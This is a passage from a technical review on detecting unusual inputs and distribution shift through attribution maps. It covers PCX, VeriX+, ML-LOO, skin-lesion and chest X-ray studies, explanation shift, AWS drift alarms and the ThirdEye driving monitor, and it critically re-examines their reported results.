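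### Prototypes, explanation size and scattered maps

Dreyer and colleagues introduced prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) in 2024. PCX records how much each filter in a layer contributed to the predicted class, which gives one list of contributions per image. For each class, it fits a few clusters to the lists from the training images, and the cluster centres are the prototypes. A horse class might have one prototype for horses in a field and another for riders at a show. PCX flags a new image if its list is improbable under the clusters of the predicted class.

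PCX resembles SpRAy but compares filters instead of positions, so a tag can contribute in the same way wherever it appears in the picture. PCX can also show which filters contributed more or less than in the nearest prototype, which a developer can then investigate. Unlike GAIA, PCX needs the training images.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the size of an explanation to flag unusual inputs. Their system, VeriX+, looks for a set of pixels $A$ such that, if those pixels stay fixed, no change of up to $\epsilon$ in the other pixels can alter the predicted class. A verification program proves this for all such changes instead of testing a sample of them. VeriX+ also ensures that $A$ contains no unnecessary pixels, though a different set could be smaller.

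In a linear model, the size of the explanation depends on how close the prediction is to changing. Suppose the score is 0.55 above the threshold, and changing any one of ten pixels by up to $\epsilon$ can lower it by at most 0.1. Five pixels can then vary without changing the prediction, because together they lower the score by at most 0.5, and the explanation consists of the other five. If the score is 0.15 above the threshold, only one pixel can vary and the explanation needs the other nine.

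Wu and colleagues tested this on a network trained to classify handwritten digits, using 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, all greyscale and the same size. Explanation size separated the photographs from the digits with an AUROC of 93% and the traffic signs from the digits with 98%, better than the highest class probability in both cases. But this is an easy test, because digit images are mostly black and average brightness might separate them from photographs about as well.

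Explanations for another digit network averaged 177 of 784 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones, so a large explanation can come from a badly written digit rather than an unfamiliar kind of input. The calculation is also slow, averaging 42 seconds per image for a convolutional digit network and about 250 seconds for one that reads traffic signs.

In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) look for a different kind of unusual input, the adversarial example. An attacker makes one by altering an ordinary picture slightly, often invisibly, so that the network misclassifies it. The method uses occlusion, setting one input value at a time to zero and recording how much the probability of the predicted class drops. They found that these attributions vary more for adversarial examples, perhaps because attacks push pictures into a region where the network's output is unstable.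 Their warning score is the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the attributions. If the middle half lies between −0.01 and 0.02 for the original picture and between −0.10 and 0.15 for the altered one, the score rises from 0.03 to 0.25.

This works badly when the attacker makes the network confident in the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues therefore compute the same range for neurons in the middle layers, where traces of the uncertainty may remain, and train a logistic regression to combine the ranges. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet and a standard attack by Carlini and Wagner, the combined method had an AUROC of 0.995. At a false alarm rate of 1% on normal pictures, it caught 86% of the attacks, compared with 57% for the best competing method.

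The AUROC can overstate how well the method detects attacks, though. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, it was still 0.958, but the method caught only 7% of the attacks at the same false-alarm rate. The logistic regression was also trained on 1,000 examples of each attack it had to detect. An attacker who knows about the detector could also look for changes that keep the attributions close together.

### Ink and colour charts on skin photographs

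The inventors of each method ran these tests themselves. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 detectors, including GAIA-A and PCX, across 3,795 combinations of settings. Most of its unusual inputs were ordinary pictures with one foreign object, which is closer to what a hospital might encounter than a house number among photographs of animals.

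For their main test, they trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using 25,266 photographs without rulers, ink marks or colour charts. The detectors then had to tell 6,316 similar clean photographs from photographs with ink or a chart. Each result is an average over 25 networks trained from different random seeds.

Anthony and colleagues sorted the ink and charts by how much their colour differed from the average lesion colour, a reddish brown with red, green and blue values of (176, 116, 77). For a red chart with an average of (222, 52, 57), the distance is

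$$\sqrt{(222-176)^2 + (52-116)^2 + (57-77)^2} \approx 81,$$

while for a black chart it is 124. They counted charts with a distance below 90 as similar to a lesion, which includes red, orange and yellow. For ink, only red counted as similar.

Most detectors did better on objects with lesion-like colours, although one might expect objects that resemble the training data to be harder to detect. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which many people who were counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

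Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts, turning the lesion-like ones black and giving the others the average colour of a lesion. The table shows AUROC in percent for ResNet18 networks, where 50 is chance. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's internal activations for a picture are from those for the training pictures.

| Detector | Ink: red / other colours | Lesion-like charts: original → black | Other charts: original → lesion colour |
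|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-A | 68.9 / 65.6 | 50.6 → 46.7 | 47.7 → 50.5 |
| PCX | 75.6 / 64.8 | 95.2 → 88.7 | 94.5 → 92.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.0 / 63.6 | 96.7 → 93.8 | 95.4 → 96.1 |
| Highest class probability | 69.8 / 68.7 | 57.5 → 55.3 | 55.4 → 61.7 |

GAIA-A was no better than guessing at detecting colour charts. With two other network designs it was worse than guessing, scoring about 42% with VGG16 and 34% to 37% with a vision transformer. Scores below 50% mean that it usually rated a photograph with a chart as more normal than one without. Chen and colleagues had warned that GAIA does poorly on transformers, but that warning doesn't cover VGG16, which is a convolutional network. GAIA-A was also sensitive to how the network was trained. Its score fell to 49% on red ink and 53% on other ink when training included slight random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation.

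This is consistent with the earlier results, because a chart in the corner of a skin photograph is a much smaller change than a different kind of picture. The lesion classifier also has only two classes, which may give GAIA-A less information than 10 or 1,000 classes would. Anthony and colleagues did not test GAIA-Z. Still, someone who chose GAIA-A for its CIFAR results would have had no protection against this shift.

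PCX found the charts almost as well as the Mahalanobis detector did, but it scored only 71% on them with VGG16 and 55% to 56% with the transformer. On ink, it lost almost 11 points when the colour was unlike a lesion's. The PCX scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Anthony and colleagues reported the best of 21 layers for each kind of object. A hospital could not choose that layer without examples of the objects it wanted to detect. GAIA-A had only one setting, so its scores were not raised in this way.

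### How large is the colour effect?

Averaged over ink and charts, detection fell by 7.1 points for the 17 methods, including PCX, that use a network's internal features and by 1.5 points for the 13, including GAIA-A, that use its output or second-to-last layer. Anthony and colleagues conclude that the effect is stronger for feature-based methods.

Their detailed results show that this difference comes almost entirely from the ink. On charts, the average drop was 2.1 points for feature-based methods and 2.0 for the others. On ink, it was 12.1 points for feature-based methods and 1.0 for the others. But the collection has only 22 photographs with red ink alone, compared with more than 2,300 in the other colours. Training 25 networks shows how much the result varies between networks, but all of them were tested on the same 22 photographs. If those happened to have unusually large or central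 marks, they would be easier for all 25 networks to detect. The chart test had 947 lesion-like charts and 1,186 others, so its drop of about 2 points is the more dependable estimate.

The recoloured charts give better evidence that colour itself matters, because only the colour changes. Turning lesion-like charts black made all four detectors in the table worse. Giving the other charts the colour of a lesion improved three detectors but made PCX slightly worse, so the editing itself may have had some effect.

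Anthony and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on what the network learned to look for. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and added small squares of different brightness to the test pictures. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was about 6 points lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. They then darkened the heart in every X-ray and trained new networks. With these networks, the AUROC was about 4 points lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. The squares were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the training pictures.

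### Harmful objects that leave no trace in the map

Attributions are especially poor at flagging unusual objects that a classifier ignores. For example, the toy horse classifier uses only the shape of a horse and the copyright tag. A coffee stain elsewhere on the photograph would not change the score, the gradients or any attribution map, so a method that uses only these quantities could not detect it.

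Failing to flag this stain is harmless because it doesn't affect the answer. But a stain that hides the horse turns the shape feature from 1 to 0, and the map is then identical to that of a photograph without a horse. The stain has changed the answer without receiving any attribution. Ink that covers the edge of a lesion can do the same. On the skin photographs, purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9, so a good detector should have caught these pictures.

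However, what the classifier ignores can't explain the whole colour effect. Some of the 40 detectors, such as Deep SVDD, are separate networks that never use the lesion classifier, and they also did worse on colours unlike a lesion's. They learned from the same kind of photographs, though, so they may have developed similar blind spots.

For methods like the Mahalanobis detector, Anthony and colleagues propose a more specific cause. If $a$ is a picture's list of activations and $\mu$ is the average for the training pictures, the squared distance is

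$$d^2 = \sum_k \frac{\bigl(v_k^\top (a - \mu)\bigr)^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $v_k$ are the main directions in which the training pictures vary and $\lambda_k$ is the variance along each of them. A shift of 3 units adds 9 to the squared distance if the variance is 1, but only 1 if the variance is 9. In the networks they examined, the activations that distinguished red ink from other ink tended to lie along directions with high variance (a rank correlation of 0.47). The detector therefore treats a large change in colour as normal variation.

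To repair this, Anthony and colleagues found the five directions that best separated lesion-like charts from the others and removed them from the activations. On ink in colours unlike a lesion, the Mahalanobis detector improved from 63.6% to 75.8%, while its score on red ink barely changed. Removing ten directions made it worse than before, and another method, XOOD-M, got worse even with five. They note that PCX would not benefit because of how it works. The repair also needs examples of foreign objects in several colours, though these can differ from the objects that appear in later inputs.

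### Masked pictures are unusual too

Using ML-LOO, occlusion, LIME or most versions of SHAP to find unusual inputs is circular, because these methods create unusual inputs to measure attributions. Occlusion, for example, covers part of a picture with a grey or black square. Few training photographs contain such a square, so the covered picture is itself out-of-distribution. Anthony and colleagues added the same kind of square to X-rays as foreign objects, each covering 1% of the picture.

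The drop in the score therefore reflects both the loss of the evidence in the patch and the network's response to the cover. Suppose covering plain skin next to a lesion with a black square lowers the probability of "benign" from 0.9 to 0.7. The map assigns an attribution of 0.2 to the skin, although the skin may have contributed nothing and the network may have responded to the square as it would to black ink. Researchers call this distortion missingness bias.

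A detector that relies on such a map flags a picture as unfamiliar based on the network's outputs for covered copies, which are themselves unfamiliar. The covers probably distort some maps more than others, because a black square stands out more on pale skin than on a dark lesion. An ordinary photograph could therefore have a scattered map and trigger a false alarm. The detector could still work if the covers distorted all maps equally, because the developer sets the threshold on normal pictures with the same covers.

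Training the classifier on partly covered pictures would make such pictures less unusual to it, but the maps would then describe a different classifier from the original. Another option is to fill the patch with plausible content instead of covering it with a square, though the result then depends on the filling method.

ML-LOO limits the distortion by changing only one value at a time. This is slow because a CIFAR picture has 3,072 values and each needs its own run of the network. VeriX+ keeps every changed pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value, so every altered picture looks much like the original. GAIA needs no masks because it takes its gradients at the original picture, but those gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes, not the effect of removing the ink.

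## Monitoring a deployed model through its attributions

Detectors such as GAIA and PCX test one picture at a time, so they don't help when inputs change gradually. If a bank's loan applicants are two years older on average than they used to be, no single application looks unusual. The bank can't check its model's accuracy on these applicants, because it won't know who repaid until years later. A monitor therefore compares a batch of new inputs with a reference batch, without using correct answers.

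It can compare the inputs themselves, the model's predictions or its attributions. Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed comparing attributions for tabular data. They call a change in the distribution of a model's attributions an explanation shift. A follow-up by Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, turned the idea into a detector with four steps:

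1. Compute Shapley values for reference rows that the developers held back from training. (The model may have overfitted its training rows, which would make them a misleading reference.)
2. Compute Shapley values for the new rows, using the same model.
3. Train a second classifier, usually a logistic regression, to tell from a row's attributions whether the row is old or new.
4. Measure this classifier's AUROC on rows it has not seen.

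An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the model treats the new rows much like the old ones, within the limits of what the second classifier can detect. If there were no real difference, the AUROC would fall between about 0.475 and 0.525 in 95% of cases with 1,000 old and 1,000 new rows in the final step. If the AUROC is clearly higher, the second classifier's coefficients show which columns' attributions have changed.

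### A model that adds two columns

Suppose the model computes $f = x_1 + x_2$ and ignores a third column, $x_3$. The columns are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. For a linear model with independent columns, the Shapley value of column $i$ is

$$\phi_i = a_i(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the column's coefficient and $\mu_i$ its average in the reference data. Now let the averages of $x_1$ and $x_2$ move from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The average score stays at 1 and its spread stays the same, so the predictions look just as before. The average attributions, however, move from 0 to −1 for $x_1$ and from 0 to +1 for $x_2$.

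The table shows the best AUROC that a classifier could reach from each kind of data if the columns follow normal distributions.

| What changes | Inputs | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The averages of $x_1$ and $x_2$ trade places | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| The unused column $x_3$ rises by 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The correct labels change but the inputs do not | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

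Monitoring a model's attributions can reveal a change that doesn't show up in its predictions. It also avoids the false alarms that come from monitoring the inputs when a column the model doesn't use changes. None of these three kinds of monitoring reveals a concept shift.

The first row also shows how little the attributions add here. Each attribution is the input minus a constant, so a classifier can separate old rows from new ones equally well with either. Coefficients other than 1 would rescale the columns without changing this. For a linear model with independent columns, attributions can help only by weighting each column by how much the model uses it. A developer could get most of that benefit by running ordinary input tests and leaving out the columns with negligible coefficients.

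Even this gain depends on the test. A fitted regression rarely gives an irrelevant column a coefficient of exactly zero. If the coefficient of $x_3$ is 0.003, its attributions are tiny, but they still shift by a full standard deviation when the column does. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which doesn't change when the values are rescaled, so it would raise the same alert as before. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights would mostly ignore the column, because such small values would need a very large weight to affect its output.

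Mougan and colleagues claim another advantage for linear models, which is that attributions can reveal a change in the correlation between two columns even if each column keeps its own distribution. Their derivation uses the kind of Shapley value that fills in a missing column with values that are plausible given the others. If the new data have a correlation of $\rho$ between $x_1$ and $x_2$, this gives

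$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - \mu_1) + \frac{\rho}{2}\bigl[(x_1 - \mu_1) - (x_2 - \mu_2)\bigr].$$

The second term is zero in the reference data, where $\rho = 0$. It appears in the new data only because the calculation takes its plausible values from that data. The model still adds the same two numbers. If a monitor kept filling in values from the reference data, each attribution would have the same distribution as before.

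### When columns interact

The case for monitoring attributions is stronger when the model combines columns. Mougan and colleagues trained boosted decision trees to predict $x_1 x_2$ from two independent columns, then raised the correlation between the columns to 0.2. With 50,000 rows from each distribution, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the individual columns detected no significant shift (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same tests on each column's attributions gave p-values below $10^{-147}$.

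This is because two columns with averages of zero share the credit for their product equally, so each attribution is roughly $x_1 x_2 / 2$. When the average of the product rises from 0 to 0.2, the average of each attribution rises from 0 to 0.1. In effect, the model has learned which combination of columns to monitor. But that combination is also the prediction, so a test on the predictions should detect the change too.

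In his doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) compared the detector with seven alternatives. In one experiment, he trained a model to predict $x_1 x_2 + x_3$, then raised the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in small steps. In another, which simulates a data gap, he trained models on census income data that left out one ethnic group, then added that group to the new data in growing proportions. The table shows how closely each warning signal followed the size of the change, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

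| Warning signal | Growing correlation | Unseen group, logistic regression | Unseen group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
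| Change in the ranking of columns | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The attribution classifier is the only method that did very well in all three columns, but its lead over the closest alternative is small. The Wasserstein distance, the average distance the old predictions would have to move to match the new ones, scored between 0.95 and 0.98 without any attributions. For the unseen group, the simple test on inputs did at least as well as the attribution classifier. The thesis first describes explanation shift as better than the best baseline at detecting this kind of shift, but then reports that the difference from the input test is not statistically significant.

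The input classifier's 0.18 probably understates how useful the inputs are for detecting the shift. A logistic regression on $x_1$ and $x_2$ can't detect a change in their correlation because it only adds up weighted columns, and neither column's mean has changed. The boosted trees behind the attributions had already learned the product $x_1 x_2$. If the comparison used logistic regression on the inputs, as it did on the attributions, it would have been fairer to use boosted trees on the inputs or add a column containing $x_1 x_2$.

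The measure can also overstate how useful a signal is. A signal can rise in exact proportion to a change and still be too faint to notice. It can also go off every week when nothing has changed, and the table does not report these false alarms.

### How strong is the signal from an unseen group?

Mougan Navarro also tried seven kinds of model with six kinds of second classifier on census data. Half the new rows described people from a group labelled "Asian" that was absent from training. The AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63. It could not have been much above 0.75, because the other half of the new rows were ordinary and the second classifier could do no better than chance on those. An AUROC of 0.60 on the whole batch therefore corresponds to about 0.70 on the new group alone.

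Even when an unseen group makes up half of the data, its attributions overlap heavily with those of the other rows. If the group made up a more realistic 5%, an AUROC of 0.70 on the group would give only 0.51 for the whole batch. A monitor would need many thousands of rows to distinguish 0.51 from chance, and the AUROC wouldn't show that a missing group was the cause.

When the new group arrived, the attributions barely shifted for decision trees only one or two splits deep, and they shifted more as the models became more complex. A measure of the model's behaviour should work this way, since a tree that uses only education cannot respond to anything else about the new group. But the tree might still make more errors on that group if education relates to income differently there.

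### A Californian model in other states

A more natural test used models trained on 2014 data from California and applied to 2018 data from every state. For a model that predicts income, the 2018 data from California was closest to the reference data and the data from Puerto Rico was furthest from it, mainly because of place of birth. A table of inputs would have shown that people in Puerto Rico and California differ in where they were born. The detector also shows that the income model's use of place of birth has changed.

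Comparing tasks makes this clearer. For a model that predicts whether people still live at last year's address, the main difference in Puerto Rico was citizenship. In most other states it was ancestry, and the AUROC stayed below 0.70. The populations came from the same survey in the same years, so much of the variation in the rankings must come from what each model was trained to predict. An input test cannot show this because it doesn't use the model.

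The rankings should be treated with some caution, though. For a model that predicts commutes longer than 20 minutes, the 2023 paper names Puerto Rico as the most unusual place, mainly because of citizenship. The thesis describes the same set-up but names Kansas, because of place of birth, race and working hours. Either the result changed between runs or one of the two documents reports the wrong results for this task.

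Mougan Navarro found that LIME detected shifts about as well as Shapley values. LIME was far slower because it must fit a separate linear model for every row. Its results also depend on how one defines "nearby" rows, which can cause false alarms or missed shifts.

### An alarm is not a measure of harm

In the example with two columns, suppose the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$ both before and after the change. The attributions then shift enough for an AUROC of 0.84, but every prediction remains correct, so retraining would achieve nothing. Now suppose the correct answer changes to $x_1 - x_2$ while the inputs stay the same. The AUROC remains at 0.50, even though the model is now badly wrong.

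Later publications made more modest claims for the method. The 2022 paper concluded that explanation shift can be a better indicator of "decay of predictive performance" than shifts in inputs or predictions. The 2023 paper and the thesis state that the method cannot detect concept shift and therefore cannot predict how much performance will fall. They add that every method without labels has this limitation unless further assumptions are made, such as that no concept shift occurs.

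An example in the 2022 paper may give the opposite impression. In a section on detecting "posterior shift", another name for concept shift, the correct answer changes from $x_1^2 x_2$ to $x_1 x_2^2$ and the attributions change with it. But the changed attributions come from a second model trained on the new answers. Anyone who has those answers can check the old model's accuracy directly. Comparing the two models' attributions could then help explain the shift rather than detect it.

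Mougan and colleagues leave open whether explanation shift would work on images and text. Images are harder than tables because a pixel, unlike a table column, doesn't keep the same meaning from one example to the next. The pixel that shows a horse's ear in one photograph shows grass in another, so a classifier trained on raw attribution maps would have little to compare. Adding up attributions over regions or filters, as SpRAy and PCX do, might solve this, but it would need to be tested separately against the usual method of comparing inputs or embeddings.

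### The alarm that Amazon sells

A simpler form of attribution monitoring has been available for years in SageMaker Clarify, a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* explains that drift in live data can cause a matching drift in the attributions, and that customers can set alerts for when the attributions move past a threshold. According to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*, the monitoring jobs publish one overall SHAP value for each column, along with the model's expected value.

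The alarm rule compares the order of the columns. It uses a score called nDCG, which researchers developed to grade the results of search engines. Let $a$ be a column's overall SHAP value in the reference data. The usual calculation sorts the columns by their importance in the live data, adds up their *reference* values with less weight for lower places, and divides by the same sum in the reference order:

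$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(\text{column in live place } i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(\text{column in reference place } i)/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

A score of 1 means that the order has not meaningfully changed. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* states that the system logs a violation if the score is below 0.9. Suppose three columns have reference values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Swapping the top two gives a score of 0.87, which is logged as a violation, while swapping the bottom two gives 0.97, which is not.

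This rule takes little compute, is easy to explain, and would catch a broken data feed that makes an important column useless. But it discards most of what explanation shift measures. If the order of the columns stays the same, the score is 1 no matter how far the attributions have moved. The rule would even miss the change in attributions for the model that sums $x_1$ and $x_2$. A column's overall SHAP value is usually the average absolute value of its attributions. The attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so both overall values rise equally and the order doesn't change.

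The "change in the ranking of columns" in the table of warning signals is a test of this type, and it was among the weakest. Mougan Navarro reports that it was unstable and often levelled off while the unseen group was still growing. A test of this type can also raise a false alarm when two columns of nearly equal importance trade places by chance. The score limits this error, because swapping nearly equal reference values hardly changes the sum.

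AWS plans no new features for Model Monitor, its wider monitoring product, but existing customers can continue to use it.

### Warning a driver before the car leaves the road

The monitors described so far compare batches and can take a day to give a result, but a self-driving car needs one within seconds. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) tried to predict from attribution maps when a simulated car was about to leave the road.

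Their car used DAVE-2, a convolutional network that learns by imitating human drivers. It takes a picture from a front-facing camera and outputs a steering angle between 25 degrees left and 25 degrees right. Because DAVE-2 is not a classifier, an attribution map of its output shows which pixels affect the steering angle rather than which pixels are evidence for a class.

ThirdEye computes the maps with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to 20 copies of the picture and averages their input gradients. Stocco and colleagues call the results attention maps, but they are gradients, so the steering is sensitive to the bright pixels. In their example of normal driving, the bright pixels form two groups along the edges of the lane. A few seconds before a crash, many are in the background.

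The system reduces each map $h_t$ to one number in one of three ways:

- **HA** is the average brightness of the map.
- **HD** is the average change in brightness since the previous frame, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_p (h_{t,p} - h_{t-1,p})$, over all $n$ pixel values.
- **HRL** is a reconstruction error. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress maps from normal driving to two numbers and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar maps badly, so the error is large.

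ThirdEye then takes the highest or the average score within each second of driving. It fits a Gamma distribution (a flexible curve for positive numbers) to scores from normal driving in sunshine and sets the alarm threshold at the curve's 95th percentile, so 5% of normal seconds should trigger a false alarm.

Only HRL depends on where the bright pixels are. If the bright area moved from the lane to the trees and the map stayed equally bright overall, HA would not change. HD as printed would be zero, because the pixels that got darker would cancel out those that got brighter. (The fitted curve requires positive scores, so the software may use absolute differences instead.) The explanation for HA is also puzzling, because Stocco and colleagues expect bad driving to produce scattered maps with lower values, but the alarm goes off when the average is high. This would make sense if the software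 rescales every map to the same maximum, since a scattered map then has a higher average. Otherwise, a high average means that the steering reacts strongly to tiny changes in the picture, which could well precede a crash even if the map highlights the right places.

### What ThirdEye predicted

Stocco and colleagues collected 349 failures in a driving simulator. About a third came from 51 laps in bad conditions. Of these laps, 21 combined rain, snow, fog or changing daylight with extreme lighting, and 30 had milder weather. The other two thirds came from 20 sunny laps driven by "mutants", copies of the network that a tool had deliberately damaged, for example by training them on wrong labels.

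The comparison was with SelfOracle, a monitor introduced in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). It also uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but on the camera images instead of the maps. In its original test of 72 simulations, it predicted 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead, with false alarms in 1% of normal driving.

The table shows precision, recall and F3, averaged over one-second windows that lay one, two and three seconds before each failure. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of failures that had a warning. F3 combines them but gives much more weight to recall:

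$$F_3 = \frac{10 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{9 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

All figures are percentages and use the highest score in each window.

| Failures | HA | HD | HRL | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme conditions | 39 / 90 / 81 | 30 / 100 / 80 | 27 / 89 / 79 | 23 / 87 / 33 |
| Milder weather | 44 / 78 / 72 | 34 / 96 / 80 | 34 / 98 / 82 | 23 / 98 / 69 |
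| Mutants | 82 / 100 / 98 | 69 / 100 / 96 | 69 / 100 / 96 | 48 / 74 / 69 |
| Average | 55 / 89 / 83 | 44 / 99 / 85 | 44 / 96 / 85 | 31 / 86 / 57 |

The headline result comes from HD, which predicted 98% of failures three seconds ahead, compared with 75% for SelfOracle. At 30 miles per hour, the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds, which Stocco and colleagues consider enough to avoid the failure. They did not test longer lead times.

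SelfOracle's F3 of 33 in extreme conditions looks wrong in the table, because a precision of 23% and a recall of 87% should give about 68. The formula need not hold exactly for averages, but it comes within 7 points for the other eleven combinations of method and failure type. Replacing 33 with 68 would raise SelfOracle's overall F3 from 57 to about 69. ThirdEye would still score higher, but by about 24% instead of the reported 49%.

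Most of the remaining advantage comes from the mutants. Three seconds ahead, HD caught 94% of failures in milder weather and SelfOracle caught 93%. With the mutants, HD caught 100% and SelfOracle only 54%. This makes sense because the mutants drove in sunshine, so the camera pictures looked normal until the car left the road. Only a monitor that uses the network could detect the fault, which was in the network itself. The practical value is less clear, since a developer would hope to discover a badly trained network by testing it before release.

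Despite its high recall, the monitor may also raise too many alarms. According to the study's description of its metrics, false alarms were counted only on three sunny laps with the undamaged network. If so, an alarm that stayed on through an entire snowy lap, or whenever a mutant was driving, would count as a correct prediction of every failure and never as a false alarm. But elsewhere the study describes precision as measured in abnormal conditions, so it is unclear how false alarms were counted. Stocco and colleagues plot one mutant failure, in which the score spikes a few seconds before the car misses a bend. We would need the same plot for the safe stretches of many laps to know if this is typical.

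Even the intended false alarm rate of five percent is high for a driver. With one-second windows, it means three alarms a minute in perfect weather, unless the alarms come in clusters. That might be tolerable if each alarm only tightened the seat belts briefly, but a driver who had to take the wheel three times a minute would soon switch the system off.

Using the highest score in each window instead of the average also made a large difference, raising HD's overall F3 from 61 to 85. Stocco and colleagues say this choice can only be made by experiment, and they made it on the same 349 failures they report. Their results also come from one network design in one simulator.

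*ThirdEye* argues for maps partly because measures of uncertainty are too computationally demanding for real-time use. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) accepts that such measures are computationally demanding but objects that ThirdEye's scores are "only a proxy of the true uncertainty". The difference in computation may be smaller than it seems, because SmoothGrad needs 20 gradient calculations for every frame, while an ensemble of five networks needs five ordinary predictions, although it also requires training four extra networks beforehand.

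## Chest X-rays: does a well-placed map predict performance at another hospital?

Stocco and colleagues expected the bright pixels in attribution maps to leave the lane shortly before a crash. People who assess medical classifiers often reason in a similar way, but they use still images and judge the classifier before anyone deploys it. They expect it to work at other hospitals if its maps highlight the lungs on chest X-rays, and to fail if they highlight a corner of the image. The check is attractive because it needs no labels from the new hospital. Two studies helped make it credible, but both relied mainly on other evidence.

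### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks on data from the first two to detect pneumonia, and kept the Indiana data for testing. The table shows AUROC.

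| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their combined X-rays. This is far above its AUROC at either hospital alone, so comparing it with the 0.815 in Indiana can exaggerate the loss. The combined figure is so high because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. At these rates, about 73% of the pairs that AUROC compares combine a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with a patient without pneumonia from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gets all of those pairs right and half of the pairs within a hospital. Zech and colleagues found that this rule has an AUROC of 0.861.

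The same network was actually the best of the three in Indiana, so the table doesn't show that pooling the data did any harm there. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 0.815 could easily be off by 0.07.)

A controlled experiment gives better evidence of harm. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, AUROC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUROC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

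The study's heatmaps come from a network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, not from the pneumonia detector. This network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. The heat was strongest in the corners, and on some X-rays it marked a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to tell left from right. The maps therefore show that the token was available as a cue, but not that the pneumonia detector used it.

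Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray into 49 cells. On average, 35.7 of the cells were each enough to identify NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty, so the token wasn't necessary. The cause might be the scanner, the image processing or the file compression. This kind of cue also covers the lungs, so a pneumonia detector could rely on it and still produce a well-placed map.

A similar problem arose within Mount Sinai. Another network told portable X-rays from the inpatient wards and the emergency department apart without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's X-rays with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

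### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, drew attribution maps for networks they trained in the manner of several published COVID-19 detectors. The positive X-rays came from an online repository of 408 images, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the negative ones came from NIH's collection of 112,120. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

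The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Similarly, networks trained on the Spanish data did well on new X-rays from the same source and badly on the first dataset. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the loss. Simpler models had the same problem. The loss also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which makes concept shift a less likely cause.

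The external test had already exposed the failure, and the maps helped find the cause. DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, here negative X-rays from the training data. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

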